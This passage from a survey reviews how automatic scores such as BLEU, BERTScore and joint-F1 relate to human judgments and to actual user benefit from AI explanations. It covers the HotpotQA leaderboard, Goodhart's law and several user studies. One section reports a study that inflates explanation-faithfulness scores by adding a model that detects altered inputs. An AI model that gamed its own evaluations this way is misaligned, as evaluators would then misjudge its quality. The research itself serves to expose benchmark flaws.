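Kayser and colleagues used automatic scores to choose settings for their models. When a score tracks ratings as poorly as BLEU-4 does on VCR, choosing settings by it is close to choosing at random, so other settings might have produced explanations that people liked better. Sun later trained systems to write explanations with the help of different kinds of highlighting, and concluded from SacreBLEU and BERTScore that highlighting connections between words helps more on e-SNLI and highlighting single words helps more on ComVE, a common-sense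 dataset. Human ratings might lead to the same conclusion, but the e-ViL results give little reason to assume so.

### Explanations of wrong answers

All the rated explanations accompanied correct answers. This avoids having to decide what makes a good explanation of a wrong answer, but it makes the models harder to compare. On VCR, PJ-X answered 39.0% of the questions correctly and e-UG 69.8%, so PJ-X's rated explanations come from a smaller set of questions, which were probably easier on average.

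It also leaves out the cases where an explanation could help or harm users most. An explanation that exposes a wrong answer can prevent a mistake, while a user who can already tell that an answer is right gains little from one. The e-ViL benchmark accounts for wrong answers by multiplying a model's accuracy by its average explanation rating. For e-UG on VCR, this gives 0.698 × 0.651, or about 0.45. This effectively scores every explanation of a wrong answer as zero, even if it would have alerted the user to the error.

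He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, studied this situation with people who had to judge a model's answer without seeing the picture, as a blind user would. They replaced the reference with two checks. To measure visual fidelity, a language model turns each claim in the explanation into a yes-or-no question, and a second model answers the questions from the picture. The score is the share answered yes. Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation excludes the other possible answers. In one example, a model wrongly said that a photograph was taken at noon, citing a clock and the shadows. With the answer masked, the explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01, so its contrastiveness was 0.98/1.71, or about 0.57. Its visual fidelity was 0.50.

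Neither check penalizes an explanation for being worded unlike an annotator's, so a good reason the annotator didn't give can score well. How well the checks separated right answers from wrong ones still depended on the questions. When He et al. multiplied the two scores, the averages for right and wrong answers differed by 0.30 on A-OKVQA, a set of common-sense questions, but by only 0.06 on VizWiz, which consists of photographs and questions from blind people. *ExCritique* (2026), a tool for inspecting such explanations, uses both checks. Because they don't directly detect omissions, it adds a third, which measures the share of relevant things in the picture that the explanation mentions.

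Showing participants the combined score next to the explanation raised their accuracy in judging the model's answers by 11.1 percentage points, and they accepted wrong answers less often. The explanations were the same with and without the score, so the gain came from warning participants which ones to distrust. Users could not get this warning from BLEU or BLEURT, because both compare an explanation with a reference explanation, and a new question has none.

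## The HotpotQA leaderboard: scores, ratings and change over time

The e-SNLI, Bayesian network and e-ViL studies each compared scores with ratings at a single point in time. HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, has had a public leaderboard since 2018. The leaderboard ranks systems by a score called joint-F1. A 2020 study compared this score with how well people could tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones. A larger study in 2022 collected ratings for ten systems submitted to the leaderboard over three years, and tested whether joint-F1 became a worse guide to those ratings as developers competed to raise it.

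### Explanations made of selected sentences

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) presents 112,779 questions, most of which require facts from two articles. In the version discussed here, a system reads ten paragraphs, only two of them relevant, and has to answer the question and select the sentences that support its answer. The crowdworkers who wrote the questions also marked the supporting sentences, which serve as the reference explanation. *KGCaRe* (2026) tests question-answering systems on 500 of these questions.

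Joint-F1 combines the quality of the answer with that of the explanation. For the explanation, precision is the share of selected sentences that are in the reference, and recall is the share of reference sentences that the system selected. For the answer, the same two measures count words. The score multiplies them and combines the results:

P = P(answer) × P(sentences)

R = R(answer) × R(sentences)

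joint-F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

One question asks for the previous band of a musician in Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the band's album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the reference has five sentences. Suppose two systems both answer correctly and select three of the five. The first selects a sentence that names Malfunkshun, one saying that its singer Andrew Wood later joined Mother Love Bone, and one saying that Wood died days before "Apple" was due out. The second selects three sentences about Mother Love Bone that never mention Malfunkshun. Both have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so both get a joint-F1 of 0.75. But only the first system's sentences let a user check the answer.

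Like BLEU for free text, joint-F1 measures overlap with an annotator's explanation and involves no reader. Selecting sentences rather than writing them avoids differences in wording, but people still choose different sentences. When Yang and colleagues had other workers redo 1,000 questions, the original workers' joint-F1 was 82.55 out of 100, even though each original response was compared with the new one that matched it best. Workers agreed less about the supporting sentences than about the answers.

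Another weakness of joint-F1 is that it is 0 when an answer shares no words with the right one, even if the selected sentences would have shown the user that the answer was wrong.

### What users did with three systems

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, found two faults in existing systems. Some answers came from sentences the system had left out of its explanation, and some selected sentences had nothing to do with the answer. To fix these faults, they built two variants of a 2019 system by Qi and colleagues. "Select & Forget" chooses its supporting sentences and discards the rest of the text before answering. The other adds penalties during training for combinations such as a right answer with the wrong sentences.

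They also proposed two scores that need no reference. LocA measures how often the answer appears in the selected sentences. If A is the number of answers, I the number found inside the selected sentences and O the number found outside them, then

LocA = I/(A + O)

For the 2019 system, I was 67.48% of the answers and O was 11.55%, which gives 0.6748/1.1155, or about 0.60. The second score, FaRM, removes up to a set number of sentences and checks whether the answer changes:

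FaRM = (share of answers that change without the selected sentences) / (1 + share that change without other sentences)

A high value means that the system's answers depend on the sentences it shows and on little else.

In a user study, forty people then each saw 25 questions with the answers and explanations from one of the three systems or from the dataset, and judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives the scores out of 100 and the changes in users' judgments compared with the 2019 system.

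| System | Joint-F1 | LocA | FaRM | Correct judgments | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 system | 52.5 | 60.5 | 66.2 | – | – |
| Select & Forget | 50.7 | 70.6 | 75.5 | +9.17% | −9.25% |
| Variant with penalties | 49.7 | 67.9 | 73.3 | +10.79% | −6.43% |

Joint-F1 ranked the three systems in the reverse of their order by how often users made correct judgments. LocA and FaRM ranked them correctly by how rarely users accepted wrong answers, but not by correct judgments overall.

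Unlike the studies of BLEU and BLEURT in the previous sections, this one measured a benefit to users, but its evidence is weak because it covers only three systems. Three systems can be ordered in only six ways, so a score unrelated to user benefit would rank them in exactly the reverse order one time in six. The correlation between joint-F1 and correct judgments was −0.97, but with three data points it isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.16).

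Each system also had only about ten users, and the systems differed in their answers as well as their explanations. Users of Select & Forget underestimated its accuracy by 6.40% on average, so they may have accepted fewer wrong answers partly because they were more suspicious in general. Since every participant saw explanations, the study can't show whether any of the explanations were better than none.

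### Fifteen systems and 75 raters

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) ran a larger comparison in *How (Not) To Evaluate Explanation Quality*, the first version of *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*. They chose ten systems from the leaderboard and built five more by combining the dataset's own ("gold") answers and sentences with random ones. One of these five gave the gold answer but presented all the sentences, about 41 on average, as its explanation.

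They recruited 75 crowdworkers in the United States, five for each system. Each worker saw 25 questions and rated every explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it helped them decide if the answer was correct ("utility") and whether it helped them understand how the system had reached its answer ("consistency"). At the end, the workers rated the system's usability and the mental effort required. The researchers also recorded how long each question took. Utility here is therefore a human rating, whereas the 2020 study measured whether users made the right decision.

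| System | Joint-F1 (0–100) | Usability (0–100) | Consistency (1–7) | Utility (1–7) | Effort (1–9) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answers and sentences | 100.0 | 83.3 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 41 |
| FE2H on ALBERT | 76.5 | 97.5 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 82 |
| AMGN | 74.2 | 86.7 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 80 |
| Longformer | 73.2 | 86.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 42 |
| S2G-large | 72.3 | 88.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 51 |
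| HGN | 71.0 | 90.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 64 |
| Text-CAN | 66.0 | 86.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 94 |
| SAE | 62.9 | 86.7 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 87 |
| IRC | 59.2 | 83.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 118 |
| GRN | 58.5 | 68.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 75 |
| DecompRC | 45.2 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 43 |
| Gold answers, all sentences | 11.8 | 85.8 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 75 |
| Random answers, gold sentences | 1.9 | 20.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 44 |
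| Random answers and sentences | 0.0 | 23.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 49 |
| Gold answers, random sentences | 0.0 | 15.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 7.8 | 44 |

The constructed systems show joint-F1's weakness with wrong answers. Random answers with gold sentences have a joint-F1 of 1.9, but workers rated their utility 5.4, presumably because the sentences showed that the answers were wrong. Gold answers with all the sentences got about the same utility rating as AMGN, although AMGN's joint-F1 was more than six times as high.

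Most of the Kendall correlations that Schuff and colleagues report between automatic scores and ratings are below 0.5. They were particularly low for utility and mental effort. An appendix gives the correlations per worker task, a level at which differences between individual workers add noise. The systems' averages are less noisy. Calculated from the averages, joint-F1 has these Kendall correlations with the ratings, counting low effort and short times as good:

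| Measure | All 15 systems | Ten real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Utility | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| Low mental effort | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Short completion time | −0.04 | 0.07 |

With ten systems, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so only the correlation with usability is significant. The two columns differ most for utility. Joint-F1 separates real systems from random ones, which produces the correlation of 0.42, but it does not predict utility ratings among the real systems. Without DecompRC, which submitted only answers to the leaderboard, the correlation with utility falls to −0.28.

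The real systems may have been too similar for these raters to tell apart. Seven of the ten have average utility ratings between 6.1 and 6.4, near the top of the scale, so small random differences can reorder them. Their joint-F1 scores run from 59.2 to 76.5, so a developer could have raised joint-F1 by 17 points within this range without these ratings showing that the explanations had become more helpful.

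The researchers also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities (factors) behind many correlated measures. Joint-F1 shared no factor with any human rating, while scores for the answers alone shared one with the workers' ratings of correctness. Joint-F1 is still related to at least one rating, since it correlates with usability. The constructed systems probably contributed to the result, because two of them have perfect answers but a joint-F1 of 0 or 11.8. Still, the finding fits the objection that joint-F1 merges different qualities and measures none of them cleanly.

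By average usability rating, the gold explanations were joint ninth of the fifteen systems, tied with IRC. Seven real systems and one constructed system were rated higher. The paper's ranking table also lists the gold explanations ninth, but its text says eighth, which is correct only if the other constructed systems are excluded.

This ranking is very uncertain because each system had only five raters. If usability ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, for example, two systems' averages must differ by about 19 points for the difference to be significant. FE2H led the gold explanations by only 14. The gold explanations also had the shortest completion time and the highest correctness rating, so workers did not find them poor in general. But as on e-SNLI, a system that matched the reference perfectly would not have had a clear advantage with users over the best existing systems.

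### Did competition wear the score out?

Goodhart's law is that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. On a leaderboard, a score may track usefulness at first because better systems are better in most respects, including those the score measures. Once developers choose designs by the score, they also keep changes that raise it without helping users. The newer systems then differ from those on which researchers validated the score, so the old correlation may no longer hold.

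Schuff and colleagues calculated the correlation between joint-F1 and ratings in moving 12-month windows of leaderboard submissions. The correlations fell from moderately positive to low or negative for every rating except usability. They take this as support for Goodhart's law.

The submission dates on the official HotpotQA leaderboard show how little data each window contains. No 12-month period includes more than five of the ten rated systems, and some include only two or three. The two fullest periods that don't overlap give these Kendall correlations between joint-F1 and the systems' average ratings:

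| Submitted | Systems | Usability | Consistency | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to September 2019 | DecompRC, GRN, SAE, HGN | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| May 2020 to February 2021 | Longformer, IRC, AMGN, S2G-large, Text-CAN | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.60 |

The observed decline is not robust, because the utility figure for the later period depends heavily on AMGN, which has the highest joint-F1 of the five systems and by far the lowest utility rating. Only five people rated AMGN. If one of them was unusually strict and gave an average of 2 instead of 6, that alone lowered AMGN's average by 0.8, and adding those points back would change the correlation from −0.60 to +0.20. The moving window also makes the curve look better supported than it is, because neighboring points share most of their systems.

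The differences between systems also shrank. Utility ratings ran from 4.8 to 6.3 in the earlier group, while four of the five systems in the later group were rated within 0.2 points of each other, and three were within two points on joint-F1. Correlations usually fall when the items become more alike, because the random error in the ratings stays the same size. Gains in the leaderboard's best joint-F1 also slowed. It rose 34 points in 14 months, from 40.16 in October 2018 to 74.21 in December 2019, and then only another 3.3 points by August 2023.

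The falling correlations could therefore have at least three causes: developers may have raised joint-F1 in ways that made their systems less useful to people, explanations may have become good enough that further gains made no difference to readers, or the ratings may have been too noisy to separate similar systems. We can't tell which from these data. A better test would have many more people rate a group of older systems and a group of newer ones, with both groups covering the same range of joint-F1. If the correlation were still lower among the newer systems, Goodhart's law would be a more convincing explanation. There is similar evidence from translation, where a trained metric ranked systems better once the competition's organizers set aside the systems tuned to metrics, but it is also indirect.

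The cause matters less to a developer choosing between two strong systems, because in all three cases a lead of a point or two on joint-F1 is poor evidence that users will prefer the higher-scoring system's explanations or benefit more from them.

### Raising a score without improving the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how poorly a score can reflect what it is supposed to measure. They studied scores meant to measure the faithfulness of highlighted words. One score, comprehensiveness, is the system's confidence in its answer given the full text minus its confidence after the highlighted words are removed. A big drop suggests that the system relied on those words.

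Suppose a system is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and highlights "like", "acting" and "is great". If its confidence falls to 40% without these words, comprehensiveness is 0.3. But a text with missing words looks unlike an ordinary review. Hsia and colleagues trained a second model to recognize texts without their highlighted words, and added it to the original system. When the second model detected such a text, the combined system set the confidence in the original answer to zero. In the example, this raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, although users still see the same answer and highlights.

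On a collection of movie reviews, this trick raised one highlighting method's comprehensiveness score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the system's predictions on ordinary reviews. It raised the score for randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65. The best real method scored 0.38 without the trick, so a leaderboard ranked by comprehensiveness would have put random highlights first.

They also defeated EVAL-X, which uses a separate model to check whether the highlighted words are enough to predict the answer. Its designers meant it to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, but explanations that did this in simple ways got perfect scores.

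These experiments show that someone can inflate the scores deliberately, but not that any developer has done so. The trick wouldn't work on joint-F1 or BLEU, because both compare the explanation with a reference and don't depend on how the system responds to altered text. A similar trick might work on FaRM, which also removes sentences and checks whether the answer changes, if the system could detect that sentences were missing.

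LocA is even easier to inflate, because a system that selects every sentence is sure to include any answer that occurs in the text. The constructed system that did this had a LocA of 0.998. Low values can mislead too, as S2G-large had a LocA of only 0.12 but the third-highest usability rating of the fifteen systems. The 2022 study looked for the answer by matching strings, so a difference in formatting might account for the low value. Like joint-F1, LocA still needs to be checked against users, and its success with three systems in 2020 isn't enough to replace that check.

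### Retesting, and ranking by several scores

Schuff and colleagues recommend that researchers validate a score against people's ratings or behavior before relying on it, and repeat the validation periodically. A new task has no systems to test at first, so they accept a "grace period" in which researchers have to assume that the score works. After that, each validation involves paying participants, preparing the study and dealing with noisy responses, and researchers have to repeat it for each kind of user.

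They also want leaderboards to include regular human evaluations with room for comments. In their study, some workers commented on problems that none of the rating scales covered. One wrote, "I never totally felt like I knew how the system worked." Others considered the difficulty of a question when judging an answer, which suggests that future studies should control for it.

Schuff and colleagues' third proposal is to report several scores without combining them into one number. If developers optimize one score too much, others will probably get worse and reveal the problem. They cite accounting research in which managers made better decisions when their pay depended on several measures of a goal instead of one.

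The leaderboard uses Pareto fronts to rank systems by several scores. A system belongs to the first front if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The leaderboard gives all these systems first place, removes them and repeats the procedure for second place and below. This method doesn't require deciding how many points of usability are worth a minute of the user's time, and changing the scale of a score doesn't affect the ranking.

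For the fifteen systems, the automatic scores produced seven fronts, with the gold explanations alone in first place. The human ratings and completion times produced only three fronts, and eight systems shared first place. IRC and FE2H were level, although IRC was 61st on the actual leaderboard at the time and FE2H was first.

The system that paired random answers with gold sentences also shared first place. Workers rated it near the bottom for usability and consistency, but they dealt with its answers quickly and with little effort, probably because the answers were obviously wrong. No other system was at least as good on both speed and effort, which was enough to put it on the first front.

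Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that with many scores and few systems, almost every system ends up on the first front, and that a developer can reach it by optimizing a single score. They would give special credit only to a system that pushes the whole previous front into second place. Adding more scores would rarely remove a bad system from the first front, because it would still be the best at something. A leaderboard could require a minimum share of correct answers before ranking anything else, but its organizers would then have to decide which qualities are essential to users, a judgment Pareto fronts were supposed to avoid.

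## The human utility study: whether explanations help people answer questions

The 2020 HotpotQA study measured what people did with explanations, but covered only three systems, all of which selected sentences instead of writing their own. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on prose. People answered a question, read a language model's explanation and answered again. The researchers found almost no connection between how much an explanation helped and how close it was to the reference, which they measured only with BERTScore. A few studies have compared BLEU with what readers do with other kinds of text, and most also found weak links.

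### Answering the same question twice

Joshi and colleagues chose StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and OpenBookQA (OBQA), multiple-choice science questions. They ruled out e-SNLI because people already do that task better than machines. T5-Large (770 million parameters), T5-3B (3 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) generated the explanations. T5-Large was trained on the whole training set, while T5-3B had 128 examples and GPT-3 had six.

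Five crowdworkers answered each question before and after reading an explanation, and the majority answer counted. The researchers sorted the explanations into three categories:

- An explanation is useful if people were wrong before reading it and right afterwards.
- It is not useful if people were wrong afterwards, whatever they had answered before.
- It is "unsure" if people were right both times.

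One useful explanation concerns whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a cultural movement of the 1920s. It says the movement began in the late 1600s and Capone was born in 1888. The date for the movement is more than two centuries too early, but the explanation still led people to the right answer, which is yes.

In one unsure example, the question is whether gorillas fight with panda bears. The explanation, that gorillas live in Africa and pandas in China, is true and relevant, but people had already answered no.

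One question was whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins, and the right answer is no. The explanation says that the two have recorded together and that Atkins is known as a good friend. It counts as not useful because people answered wrongly after reading it. Another question was whether the gods Apollo and Baldur share interests, and the right answer is yes. The explanation says that Apollo is the god of the sun and the arts and Baldur is the god of light and peace. It points towards the right answer, but it also counts as not useful because people still answered wrongly.

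### Fewer than one in five explanations counted as useful

Across the three models, 17.83% of the explanations were useful on StrategyQA and 15.26% on OBQA. The StrategyQA results for each model were:

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 67.03% | 15.06% | 44.10% | 40.82% |
| GPT-3 | 60.04% | 20.30% | 25.76% | 53.93% |
| T5-3B | 56.70% | 18.12% | 35.15% | 46.72% |

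T5-Large answered the most questions correctly but had the largest share of explanations that were not useful. The same was true on OBQA, where that share was 59.83%. Three models are too few to establish whether more accurate models tend to give less useful explanations.

The share of useful explanations is low partly because the definition excluded any explanation for a question people got right at first. On StrategyQA, people were right both times on 47.16% of items, so even perfect explanations could have been useful on at most 52.84%. Explanations therefore corrected at least a third of the answers that were wrong at first.

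The "not useful" category causes a bigger problem because it combines explanations that misled people with explanations that merely failed to help. On StrategyQA, people answered 65% of the items correctly after reading the explanations. Before reading them, people had correctly answered the 47% of items in the "unsure" category, plus any of the 35% in the "not useful" category where the explanation then misled them. The explanations could therefore have changed accuracy by anything from a gain of 18 percentage points to a loss of 17. On OBQA, the range is from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 40.

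The study also had no group that answered twice without seeing an explanation. Some people change their minds when asked again, so a few of the corrections credited to explanations may have happened anyway.

### BERTScore and the three categories

The researchers compared each explanation with its reference using BERTScore, then calculated the correlation ratio, η, between that score and the three categories:

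η = √(variation between the categories' average scores / total variation in scores)

η is 0 if all three categories have the same average BERTScore and 1 if the category completely determines the score. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether useful explanations score higher or lower than the others.

For the three models together, η was 0.041 on StrategyQA and 0.055 on OBQA. For comparison, *ELI-Why* (2025), a study of how well explanations suit different audiences, reports an η of 0.425 between a standard readability formula and the educational background annotators associated with an explanation.

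Values as low as BERTScore's are about what chance would produce. StrategyQA had 458 test questions and therefore 1,374 explanations. With that many, a score unrelated to the categories would give an average η of about 0.034, and η would exceed 0.066 only one time in twenty. The OBQA percentages are consistent with a set of 249 questions, for which the average η by chance would be about 0.046.

Disagreement between the annotators can't explain why the correlation is so weak. They did disagree a lot, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18 before they read the explanations and between 0.24 and 0.47 afterwards. But even if the categories had a reliability of only 0.25, Spearman's correction for unreliability would raise the correlation from 0.041 to just 0.08.

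Whether the model had answered correctly was hardly more informative. Theil's U, the share of the uncertainty about one category that knowing another removes, was 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OBQA.

People also judged the StrategyQA explanations on eight properties, including grammar, factual accuracy, conciseness and whether the explanation gave the answer away. No single property predicted usefulness well. The pair that most raised the odds of a right answer was correct grammar and giving the answer away, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. An explanation that ends by stating the answer will help whenever the system is right, even if its reasoning is worthless. This is a weakness in how the study measures benefit, because in practice users don't know when the system is right.

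### Follow-up questions

A person who has learned something from an explanation should be able to use it elsewhere. To test this, Joshi and colleagues had GPT-3 write new questions based on the StrategyQA ones, and had three people check each of them. There were three types:

- A rephrased question asks the same thing in other words. "Was Iggy Pop named after his father?" becomes a question about whether his name was derived from his father.
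- A counterfactual question uses the same facts but has the opposite answer. A question about whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland becomes one about whether the Kremlin is bigger.
- A similar question needs some of the same reasoning. After an explanation of why fruits rich in vitamin C can be bad for health, people were asked whether oranges can be.

People answered each new question first without an explanation and then with the explanation of the original question. The table shows the percentage of follow-up questions they answered correctly, for all three models combined:

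| Follow-up question | Useful explanation | Unsure explanation | Not useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | 72.31 | 90.52 | 24.31 |
| Counterfactual | 68.20 | 55.03 | 39.26 |
| Similar | 45.69 | 71.77 | 38.54 |

The researchers compared people's answers with and without the explanations and concluded that useful explanations transfer knowledge. Useful explanations improved answers to similar questions more than unsure ones, while explanations that were not useful often made answers worse. But even after reading useful explanations, people got fewer than half of the similar questions right, no better than tossing a coin. The results for rephrased questions are also partly circular, because a rephrased question has the same answer as the original, so someone who has just got the original wrong will probably get the new one wrong too.

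The reference explanations raised accuracy on follow-up questions more than any model's explanations did. On e-SNLI, a similarity score could fail because the references were no better than the systems' explanations, but that is a less likely reason here. Explanations that were more similar to the references, as measured by BERTScore, were still not more helpful. One reason may be that a wrong detail, such as the century in the Al Capone explanation, changes very few words, as in the truck example.

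### Gen-U, a score built from follow-up questions

Joshi and colleagues also built an automatic version of the follow-up test, called Gen-U, with language models in place of the people. One model answers the follow-up questions without the explanation, and another answers them with it. Each follow-up question gets a score:

- 1 if the answer is wrong without the explanation and right with it
- 0 if it is right both times
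- −1 if it is wrong with the explanation

An explanation's Gen-U is the score it gets most often on its follow-up questions. If it gets 1, 1, 1, 0 and −1 on five questions, its Gen-U is 1. A Gen-U of 1 means useful, 0 means unsure and −1 means not useful.

Theil's U between Gen-U and the human categories was 0.227, compared with 0.035 for the accuracy of the model's answer. This is a clear improvement, but Gen-U still leaves more than three quarters of the uncertainty about the categories unexplained. The BERTScore figure of 0.041 is a correlation ratio, so it isn't on the same scale. Gen-U needs follow-up questions with known answers instead of the reference that BERTScore uses, and the researchers had to collect more than 13,000 of these questions.

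They then used Gen-U as a reward for training T5-Large to write more useful explanations. In a new test with people, the share of explanations that were useful rose from 15.06% to 17.01%, and the share that were not useful fell from 44.10% to 40.20%. On 458 questions, that is nine more useful explanations and 18 fewer that were not useful. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that training on Gen-U helps readers. The model's own accuracy fell from 67.03% to 65.06%.

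### Later models and other scores

All three models are old. The version of GPT-3 in the study answered only 60% of StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, so the share of explanations that were useful in 2023 is weak evidence of how useful explanations are today. There is also newer evidence that text written by language models can help readers. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) describes a randomized study in which people answered multiple-choice questions about texts simplified by Google's Gemini, and concludes that simplification made expert information more accessible.

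The finding about BERTScore may hold up better, since BERTScore compares two texts the same way no matter who wrote them. But the finding doesn't necessarily apply to BLEU or BLEURT. Four other studies have compared BLEU with how well people understood a text or how long they took to correct it, but none tested BLEURT or used explanations of an AI system's answers.

### Medical summaries and science news

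The most informative of these studies is *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025). A plain language summary explains a medical paper to readers without medical training. For each of 50 papers, the researchers compared one summary written by a person with six written by GPT-4 with different instructions. They asked 150 lay readers three multiple-choice questions per summary, on the study's purpose, methods and results. The readers did significantly better with the human summaries.

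For each automatic score, the researchers then estimated how much comprehension changed when the score rose by one standard deviation. Their model allowed for differences between readers and between papers. With comprehension measured from 0 to 1, the results were:

| Score | Change in comprehension | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| QAEval | 0.039 | 0.013 to 0.065 |
| BERTScore | 0.011 | −0.015 to 0.037 |
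| BLEU | 0.007 | −0.019 to 0.034 |
| ROUGE | −0.001 | −0.027 to 0.025 |
| METEOR | −0.010 | −0.036 to 0.016 |

A one-standard-deviation increase in BLEU was associated with 0.7 percentage points more correct answers, which is not significantly different from zero. Even at the top of the confidence interval, people would answer only about 0.1 more questions correctly out of three.

Of the ten automatic scores, only QAEval was significantly linked to comprehension. It also relies on a reference, but it generates questions from the reference and checks whether a program can find the answers in the summary, instead of comparing wording. The human readers had a similar task. QAEval's lead over BLEU is uncertain, though, because their confidence intervals overlap.

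These estimates come from 459 of the 1,346 complete responses. The researchers dropped readers who failed an attention check, along with the fastest and slowest quarters. This filter is severe, but they report that the full data pointed in the same direction.

Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, had people answer six questions before and after reading a science news article written by a language model. They measured learning by the normalized gain:

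g = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

Someone who gets two of the six questions right before reading and five afterwards has gained three of a possible four, so g is 0.75. This measure avoids two of the problems with the categories in the StrategyQA study, because it adjusts for what readers already knew and becomes negative when an article misleads them.

BLEU and two versions of ROUGE were almost uncorrelated with this gain, and BERTScore was only weakly correlated with it. All the confidence intervals included zero. However, the test covered only two articles on each of 20 topics, so it could have missed a moderate correlation. The scores also compared each article with the scientific paper's abstract, whereas most uses of BLEU would compare it with an article written by a person. A good news article should be worded differently from the abstract, which puts these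 scores at a disadvantage.

### Summaries of computer code

In *A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization*, Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues (2020) gave 45 students and professional programmers sections of Java code. Each section came with a short summary of what the code does, written by either a person or a neural network. Participants answered questions about the code, and graders marked their answers from 1 to 5. Answers averaged 3.52 with human summaries and 3.40 with machine summaries, a small but statistically significant difference.

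For the machine summaries, the grade had a Spearman correlation of 0.140 with BLEU and 0.151 with ROUGE. The paper's abstract reports "no correlation", but its results section describes both correlations as very weak and statistically significant. The significance is doubtful because the 564 answers concerned only 50 sections of code, and all answers about the same machine summary share its BLEU score. With 50 independent data points, a correlation of 0.140 would be far from significant.

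At least one of the human-written reference summaries was also poor. For code that copies the contents of one entry into another, the reference is "begin UML doc", so a machine summary that correctly describes the copying gets a BLEU score of 0.

### Clinical notes, where similarity does better

The strongest correlations come from a study that timed doctors as they corrected consultation notes. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) asked five doctors to listen to 57 mock consultations and correct five notes about each. Language models wrote four of the notes, and the doctor who held the consultation wrote the fifth. Correcting a model's note took 136 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for the consulting doctor's note.

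The researchers calculated each automatic score with three different references. The table shows the Spearman correlations between these scores and editing time. Signs are reversed where needed so that a positive value means notes closer to the reference took less time to edit. Levenshtein distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another.

| Score | Consulting doctor's note | Evaluating doctors' own notes | Corrected version of the same note |
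|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 0.547 | 0.453 | 0.780 |
| BERTScore | 0.497 | 0.340 | 0.688 |
| BLEU | 0.382 | 0.098 | 0.642 |

The figures in the last column are high because the reference is the corrected note, so the scores largely measure how much the doctor changed. A developer doesn't have this reference until somebody has edited the note. The figures in the first column are also inflated, because the consulting doctor's note was one of the five that the others corrected. It matched itself perfectly and was quicker to correct than the machines' notes. Even so, BLEU correlated with editing time less well than the note's length did (0.413).

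BLEU's correlation almost disappears when the reference is the evaluating doctors' own notes. These notes were lists of the main points, not finished records, so they were an unusually hard test for a score based on matching phrases.

Moramarco and colleagues suggest that Levenshtein distance, a simple count of character edits, did best because the time a doctor needs depends on how much text has to change. Similarity to a good reference can therefore be a reasonable proxy for usefulness when the user has to turn the system's text into something like that reference. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who reads an explanation to decide whether an answer is right, because they don't have to edit the text.

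## Whether explanations that people rate highly help them

Most of the studies so far compared automatic scores with human ratings and treated the ratings as the standard. But ratings are only a proxy for how much an explanation helps. In several experiments, how well people performed had little to do with their opinions of the explanations. In a 2026 study of logic questions, though, the highest-rated explanations also helped the most.

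Researchers still use ratings as their main outcome. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that added text written by a language model to charts and images explaining a system's predictions. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26, and the paper concludes that such text can make these explanations more usable. Neither rating measures whether participants understood the predictions better.

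### Predicting what a system will do

A system is simulatable if a person can predict its output for a new input. Someone who understands why a system behaves as it does should be able to do this, and researchers can check the prediction against the system's actual output.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two kinds of simulation test. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of a system's inputs and outputs and predicted its output for new inputs. Then they saw the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the system's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They then repeated the prediction with an explanation of the original output. In one item, the edit to the movie review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" replaced "sucks"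 with "bothers" and changed a few other words, and participants had to say whether the system would still call the review positive.

One system labeled movie reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The systems were wrong on half the test items, so participants couldn't succeed just by working out the right answer. The 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

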